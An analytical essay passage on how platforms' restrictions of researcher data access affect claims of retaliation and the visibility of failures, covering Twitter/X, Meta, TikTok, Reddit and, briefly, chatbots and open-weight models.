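Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders publish 30 damaging studies of a company at random times over ten years. Ten years is about 520 weeks, so the chance that a particular study did not appear in the eight weeks before a given date is 512/520. The chance that none of the 30 did is (512/520)³⁰, or about 63%. A company that cut off researchers' access on a random date would therefore have about a 37% chance of doing so within eight weeks after a damaging study, which would look like retaliation.

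The figure falls quickly when damaging studies are rare or the gap is short:

| Damaging studies in ten years | Dates within 4 days after one | Within 8 weeks | Within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 1% | 14% | 40% |
| 30 | 3% | 37% | 79% |

Assuming 30 studies, a closure within eight weeks would be only 2.7 times as likely from a retaliating company as from one acting at random, even if retaliating companies always acted within that time. This is weak evidence of retaliation. TikTok's four-day gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

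The example's figure of thirty studies in ten years is probably too low for the largest platforms. According to Samuel, Twitter's free access supported more than 17,500 academic papers between 2020 and 2023. If only one in a thousand embarrassed the company, that would be about 18 in four years, compared with 12 at the example's rate. There was much less research on Midjourney in early 2024, so the timing of Southen's bans is stronger evidence of a connection than the same gap would be at Twitter.

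Real studies cluster around elections rather than appearing at random. Platforms also tend to change their rules on political content around elections, so coincidences may be more common than the table implies. It is also easy to choose the time limit after seeing the gap between a study and a closure. Someone who would have accepted eight weeks, six months or a year as suspicious will find almost any closure suspicious.

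### Rival explanations

Most closures have several plausible causes. *The post-API age of social media data access*, a history of six platforms over about 20 years, attributes changes in access to scandal, regulation, leadership turnover and commercial pressure. A useful test of each explanation is which closures it would fail to predict.

Cost is a good explanation for Twitter's prices and a partial one for the end of CrowdTangle. But it can't explain why Facebook disabled a few academics' accounts, which saved almost nothing, or why X paid lawyers to sue nonprofits.

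Privacy law gives companies a reason to vet researchers and limit what they can keep. That reason is consistent with Facebook's 2018 changes to its login system and, to some extent, with the Instagram add-on. However, Burnat and Davidson found that Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit all gave commercial partners more access than researchers. Companies answer that contracts bind their business customers, but universities sign data agreements too. Privacy law therefore doesn't explain why an approved academic should get less access than a paying customer.

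The value of posts as AI training data is the best explanation for Reddit restricting access, and it probably contributed to X doing the same. It can't explain Facebook's actions in 2018 and 2021, which came before ChatGPT made such data so valuable. It also gives a company little reason to hide a hashtag count, which is useless for training a model.

Burnat and Davidson instead link restrictions to the launch of AI features, but several of their eight examples are weak. One is Twitter's 2021 academic program, which gave researchers more data than before. Another is TikTok's lack of an API, but TikTok had never had one to restrict. They also pair Twitter's 2023 prices with the chatbot Grok, which came out about nine months after Twitter announced the end of free access. The base-rate problem applies here too. With 30 AI launches in ten years, 79% of dates would fall within six months after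 a launch, so a restriction could easily follow one by chance.

The change of owner mattered at Twitter, where Elon Musk ended free access within months and later sued critics. But Facebook and Reddit restricted researchers without a change of leadership, and TikTok kept its written rules for American academics after its US business changed owners. New owners seem to matter when they bring different priorities or dismiss the staff who ran a program.

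Some researchers lose access for security reasons that have nothing to do with their findings. In November 2019 the messaging service Telegram banned dozens of researchers during an operation with Europol, the EU's police agency, against Islamic State accounts, according to the Washington Institute. People who study extremists can look like extremists to a moderation system, much as log4j looked like an attacker to OpenAI's. Security is a less convincing explanation when a company goes after one critic over a small amount of public data, as X did.

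In *The World's Growing Information Black Box*, Faust and Arnaudo (2025) attribute the loss of access to both cost and embarrassment. Both had worked for the National Democratic Institute, an American nonprofit, and had spent years teaching groups around the world to use tools such as CrowdTangle. They argue that platforms came to see data access as a "cost center" and transparency as a risk, with little benefit in return. Criticism had at first led platforms to release more data, because they wanted to appear responsive after posts on Facebook contributed to violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Many of their leaders later considered this a mistake.

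Faust and Arnaudo offer no internal documents. Their unpublished survey of 28 groups found that 75% of respondents considered research on platforms harder than before, but it can't show the platforms' motives. Still, their account fits the CrowdTangle emails better than an explanation based on simple revenge. Alex Schultz, for example, was worried about stories that reporters had not yet written.

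A company that fears embarrassment may close a tool to prevent the next damaging study, even if no recent study has provoked it. Such a closure would not count as retaliatory under a definition that requires a response to a particular finding, and a search for closures soon after studies would miss it. Retaliation in the strict sense may therefore be fairly rare even if fear of embarrassment often influences companies' decisions.

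The same reasoning could explain why companies sometimes widen access. OpenAI and Anthropic may gain trust from regulators and customers by giving outside evaluators access, a benefit Facebook's executives apparently did not see in CrowdTangle.

### Data that could produce a rate

To measure retaliation, researchers would have to start with studies and follow them forward, instead of starting with closures and looking back. A usable dataset would need these features:

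1. A list of studies of each company, drawn from journals, newsrooms and nonprofits chosen in advance. People who don't know what happened next would judge how damaging each one was.
2. A comparison group of neutral or favorable studies that used the same kind of access.
3. The outcome for every team after fixed periods, such as eight weeks and one year. Possible outcomes would include a ban, a legal threat, a refused renewal, a correction of the problem, wider access and no change.
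4. A separate record for closures that affect everyone. Otherwise the end of CrowdTangle would count as hundreds of punishments.
5. Confidential reports from researchers who received private threats or dropped a project.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of 200 damaging studies were followed by the team losing access within a year, compared with two of 200 neutral ones. The rate after damaging studies would be 3%, but 1% would have lost access anyway, so the findings would account for about two percentage points. A difference of four cases could easily be chance, so measuring losses this rare would require a large dataset.

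European law already provides part of the data by requiring platforms to tell the EU how many access requests they receive and approve, according to Bruns. These figures give a better total than voluntary reports. The process for requesting internal data is still too new to provide much evidence, since regulators had received only 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026). If regulators also recorded whether each applicant had published critical work about the platform, they could compare critics' approval rates with those of other applicants.

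An experiment like the 2017 one by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues would provide stronger evidence. Equally qualified researchers could submit similar proposals in pairs, with one member of each pair having criticized the company. There are far fewer large platforms than makers of consumer electronics, so each platform would have to receive many applications. Recruiting might also be difficult, since two researchers withdrew from the 2017 experiment because they feared that companies would retaliate.

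## What lost access does to the visibility of failures

When a company closes access, researchers see less of its system, whatever the company's motive. The loss is easier to measure than the motive, but most available figures count publications, which only roughly indicate how many failures go unnoticed.

### Fewer studies of Twitter

Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, counted 27,453 studies that mentioned Twitter alongside words such as "data" or "API" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The yearly number had risen every year since 2006, then fell by 13% in 2023, when Twitter began charging for API access. The researchers checked by hand at least 50 results from each research database they searched, and between 80% and 97% were relevant.

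That drop was probably an artifact. The team's count stopped on 12 December 2023, before the databases could have listed all of that year's papers. A later version of *RIP Twitter API* covers 33,306 studies up to 2024. It shows that the number of studies grew by about 25% a year until 2022, did not grow in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. A fall in 2024 makes more sense than one in 2023, because most papers published in 2023 presumably used data that researchers had collected before the prices changed.

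If 25% growth had continued for two more years, the 2024 total would have been 56% above that of 2022. It was about 13% below, so roughly 44% of the expected studies did not appear. Attributing that whole shortfall to the closure would overstate its effect, because researchers in some fields were already losing interest in Twitter. In *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics*, Smith, Gould and Manley (2025) examined 1,409 papers that used social media to study cities and found that Twitter's share was falling from 2022, before the new prices. They say the reasons are unclear.

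*From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2026) gives the most recent count, based on a search of the titles and abstracts of 2,139 contributions to a leading social media research conference.

| Contributions mentioning | 2012–2016 | 2022–2026 | 2026 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter or X | 45.7% | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| Reddit | 1.2% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Harms such as misinformation or harassment | 12.3% | 38.1% | – |

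A paper can mention Twitter without using its data, so these figures measure researchers' attention more than their access. Abstracts have also become longer, which gives them more room to mention harm, but most of the increase remains when only the title and first 100 words are counted. Researchers have therefore become more interested in harm during the years when platforms restricted access.

Some of the move away from Twitter is healthy. *A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024* found that about 51% of the studies used Twitter, which about 21% of Americans use. Only 17% used YouTube, which about 84% of Americans use. Bruns described the spread of research across more platforms as "not entirely unwelcome", but added that researchers still mostly study the platforms that give them access. Many went to Reddit, which is now closing its public API.

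Researchers can't study some kinds of failure by switching to another platform. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) warns that without current data from X, nobody can properly test bot detectors or identify new networks of bots there. Losing a single data field can also end a project. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) relied on a field naming the application behind each tweet to identify advertisements. Twitter withdrew both the field and the researchers' free access while they were still collecting data.

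None of the publication counts separates studies like these from harmless ones, so a lost paper on tourists' favorite parks counts the same as one on advertising violations.

### What approved researchers can't retrieve

Researchers with official access may see much less than ordinary users do. Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen measured this gap in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*. They ran an Instagram account from July to November 2024, during the American presidential campaign, and a TikTok account in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Each account posed as an adult man in Switzerland and followed political accounts. A program scrolled through the recommendations, recorded every post, and liked the ones an AI model judged relevant to the election. It collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours.

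Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts in TikTok's Research API and the Meta Content Library. TikTok let them look up each video by its ID. Meta's library uses different IDs from Instagram, so they had to find each account and then search for the post's caption. They checked 79 posts without captions by hand.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
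| Data fields available to researchers, as a share of those sent to a user's browser | 17% | 42% |
| Apparent main reason for missing posts | The post had left the platform | The account had too few followers |

The Instagram result is out of date. It reflects Meta's old rule, which excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers from the library. Those accounts had posted 49% of what the test account saw. Meta's current minimum of 100 followers would exclude only 2.5%, so Meta has closed most of the gap, at least for a feed like this one. But studies that used the library under the old rule may have missed about half of what Instagram was recommending.

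TikTok's gap has a different cause. By 4 March 2025, 23% of the videos were no longer available on TikTok itself, nearly as many as the API failed to return. So the missing videos were probably mainly ones that their creators had deleted or made private, or that TikTok had taken down. At least 32% of the missing videos had been played more than 100,000 times.

The losses were also uneven. Only 54% of the political videos were still online in March, compared with 79% of the others. Political videos made up 9.7% of the videos shown to the account but only about 6.8% of those that survived, so a researcher who used the surviving videos to estimate how political the feed was would have got a figure 30% too low. A study of videos that break TikTok's rules would probably be further off, because TikTok tries to remove those videos, and each removal also removes evidence that TikTok had recommended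 the video.

The higher losses among political videos may be specific to videos about the far-right party Alternative for Germany, because the AI model's instructions for TikTok asked whether a video supported that party. The audit also can't show how many of the videos TikTok removed and how many their creators deleted.

Meta doesn't publish definitions of the missing data fields, but the names of some of Instagram's suggest that they show whether the company had limited sharing of a post, detected AI-generated content in it or refused to let someone promote it. Researchers who can't see these fields may find a harmful post without learning whether Instagram had tried to contain it.

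Both companies' tools also omitted live streams and posts designed to disappear after a day. Meta limited researchers to 500,000 comments a week, but the ten most discussed posts in the audit had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each.

The exact percentages come from only one account on each platform, so they may not apply to other feeds. They also can't be used to rank the two companies, because the elections, dates and types of feed were different. But the bias on TikTok probably runs in the same direction on other platforms, because researchers lose deleted posts there too.

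### What can replace official access

Britain has spent a year looking for other ways to get this data. The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an independent expert group, found that researchers still face significant barriers to studying subjects such as children's wellbeing, misinformation and national security (Smart Data Research UK, *Final report*, 9 September 2026). It had told members of parliament in March that access was fragmented and largely controlled by the platforms (Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, 2026).

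*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou et al., 2026) says that no single mechanism is likely to be enough. The Taskforce recommends developing three together: scraping, data donation and an independent intermediary, a body created by law that would obtain internal data from platforms for researchers. Regulators could soon publish clearer guidance on scraping, and a legal safe harbor could follow. The intermediary would take longest. Parliament created powers for a researcher access scheme in 2025, but the intermediary's funding, governance and technical design are still undecided.

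This combined approach is sensible because researchers can answer different questions with different substitutes for official access. The table compares the two substitutes the Taskforce would develop now with three that researchers already use.

| Method | Cost | Legal risk | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Low per post, but programs need frequent repair | High for account holders in the United States, lower for eligible researchers under EU rules | Public posts in large numbers | Private feeds and posts already removed |
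| Data donation | High, because volunteers are hard to recruit | Low for exported files, higher for browser tools | What real people saw | People unwilling to take part |
| Test accounts | Moderate | Fake accounts and automation usually break the terms | What the system shows a chosen profile | How many real users have a similar experience |
| Court disclosure | Very high for the parties, low for readers | Low for readers of public filings | Internal decisions and figures | Sealed documents and matters outside the dispute |
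| Leaks | Low for readers | Very high for the source | Motives and unpublished findings | Whatever the source didn't copy |

Scraping is the best substitute for an API for studying public posts. It can even be better than an API, because a researcher who saves posts as they appear has a record of those later deleted. Data donation is better for learning what people saw, but most people asked may never provide usable files, as in the German study of Facebook users.

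Test accounts are particularly useful for checking the official tools. Bekavac and Mayer found posts missing from the APIs only because they had a separate record to compare. They acknowledge that their method conflicted with both companies' research terms, which restrict scraping and combining the official data with other sources. If all researchers obeyed those terms, nobody outside the companies could establish how complete the official data was.

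Court cases and leaks can reveal a company's own measurements, but outsiders can't choose the subject and may have to wait years. The emails about CrowdTangle became public about ten months after executives wrote them, which was fast for this kind of disclosure. A lawsuit can also end in a settlement before much of the evidence becomes public.

Settlements can also raise new questions. Boutopoulou notes that in August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits for American teenagers and restrictions on late-night use. Donated phone records might show whether some teenagers spend less time on Instagram as a result, but Meta could answer that for all of them from its own records.

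Regulators can sometimes demand such records. In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled that TikTok, X and Meta must give the British regulator Ofcom "vast quantitative data" on how they moderate harmful content (Hudson, 2026, *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*). The case was the first legal test of Ofcom's power to request data under the Online Safety Act. The ruling gives Ofcom information that no scraper could collect, but independent researchers will benefit only if Ofcom publishes or shares it.

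### One bad answer and a rate of bad answers

Cutting off outside researchers hides how common failures are much more than it hides individual failures. Anyone with an account can still publish a dangerous answer they got from a chatbot. That proves the failure is possible but doesn't show whether the chatbot gives such answers once a year or a thousand times a day, or which users receive them.

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot answers 100 million medical questions a month and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. Users would receive 10,000 dangerous answers a month, but a researcher who sent 1,000 typical questions would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If she saw none, she might think the chatbot was safe. If she saw one, she might estimate the rate at one in 1,000, which is ten times too high.

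Sending more questions would solve only part of the problem, because the rate also depends on what real people ask. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice in 5% of its answers to questions written in teenage slang and 0.1% of its answers to other dieting questions. A researcher could establish both figures by testing. But the overall rate would be about 0.15% if slang made up 1% of dieting questions, and about 1.1% if it made up 20%. The researcher would need the company's logs to find out which share was closer to the real one.

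AlgorithmWatch faced a similar problem when it could not get the data it sought for studying sexualized images on X. A user could prove that such images were on X by finding a few. To estimate how common they were, AlgorithmWatch would have needed a representative sample of posts, along with view counts to estimate how many people had seen them. Much of this information is public, and European law now entitles qualified researchers to request it. But only X would know how many images it had removed, how long each had been up and how many people had complained.

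Without that data, it is hard to settle a dispute over how common failures are. X could call the known examples rare, critics could call them typical, and the public could not check either claim. This may suit a company whose failures are common, but it is bad for one whose failures are rare, because a few shocking screenshots can define its reputation.

Embedded assessors may see some of an AI company's usage data, but they work on a few agreed subjects. Researchers could also use donated chat histories to see what volunteers asked and what the chatbot answered, though people would probably be reluctant to share the conversations in which something went badly wrong.

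### Do open-weight models keep failures visible?

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run a copy that the developer can't withdraw or change. If someone reports a failure, others can repeat the test on the same version years later. By contrast, OpenAI's warnings stopped people from repeating the published data extraction test in ChatGPT.

Open weights also make large tests easier. A researcher can send a million prompts without breaking a limit on automation. She can examine the model's internal workings too, which might help explain a failure she has found. The main costs are computing power and skilled staff, which a small university team may not be able to afford for the largest models.

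Open-weight models therefore do make it easier for outsiders to see failures that a prompt can reproduce, but they may make failures in everyday use harder to see. When people run a model on their own computers, the developer has no central log of their conversations, so there may be no record for a regulator to demand or a court to disclose. Users can also modify the model or remove its safeguards, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure that an outsider finds.

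A downloaded model may also behave differently from the developer's own chatbot, even if both use the same weights. The chatbot may have hidden instructions, search tools and filters that the download lacks. A study of the download could miss problems these additions cause, or report problems they prevent. Findings about an open model are only weak evidence about a closed rival, since the two companies may have trained their models quite differently.

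### Fewer reports or fewer failures?

A company could reply that outsiders find fewer failures because there are fewer to find, and sometimes this is true. People stopped finding new examples of Twitter's biased photo cropping largely because Twitter stopped cropping most photos automatically.

There is little evidence for the reply as a general explanation. Nobody appears to have counted how many reports of platform failures outsiders publish each year, so it isn't clear that the number has fallen. The publication counts show fewer studies of Twitter, but those counts include studies that don't report failures, and the share of conference papers that mention harm has risen.

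Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's permission can help test whether failures have become rarer. If they have, users' complaints and surveys of what people encounter should also show a decline. If the decline appears only in studies based on official data, lost access would be the better explanation. In one recent measurement of this kind, Ofcom found no significant change in British children's exposure to harmful content nine months after new safety duties took effect, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). That doesn't support the idea that failures are disappearing, although it covers only one country and a short period.

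Researchers could also compare the share of studies that find a serious failure before and after a closure. Suppose 40 of 100 studies found one before, and 10 of 25 did afterwards. The number of reports would have fallen by three quarters, but the share would still be 40%, which suggests that researchers were looking less and finding problems just as often. If only 10 of 100 later studies had found a failure, the company's explanation would be more plausible. The comparison works only if the earlier and later studies are similar, because researchers with little access may save it for cases they already suspect.

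X may soon make a better test possible. Once it provides the free access it has promised European regulators, eligible researchers could take random samples of posts from before, during and after the years of restricted access, and judge them all by the same standard. If harmful posts were as common in 2024 as in 2022, a lack of reports from 2024 would be weak evidence of X's safety. A low rate of harmful posts in the 2024 sample would be harder to interpret, because X or its users may have since deleted the worst ones. Samples that researchers scraped at the time would help to show whether this had happened.

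Outsiders can put the same questions to each new version of a chatbot and count the bad answers. They would need to keep some questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass the test without fixing the wider problem. Even then, they would learn only how the model handles their questions. To show that its users encounter fewer failures, the developer would have to release usage figures and let someone independent check how it produced them.
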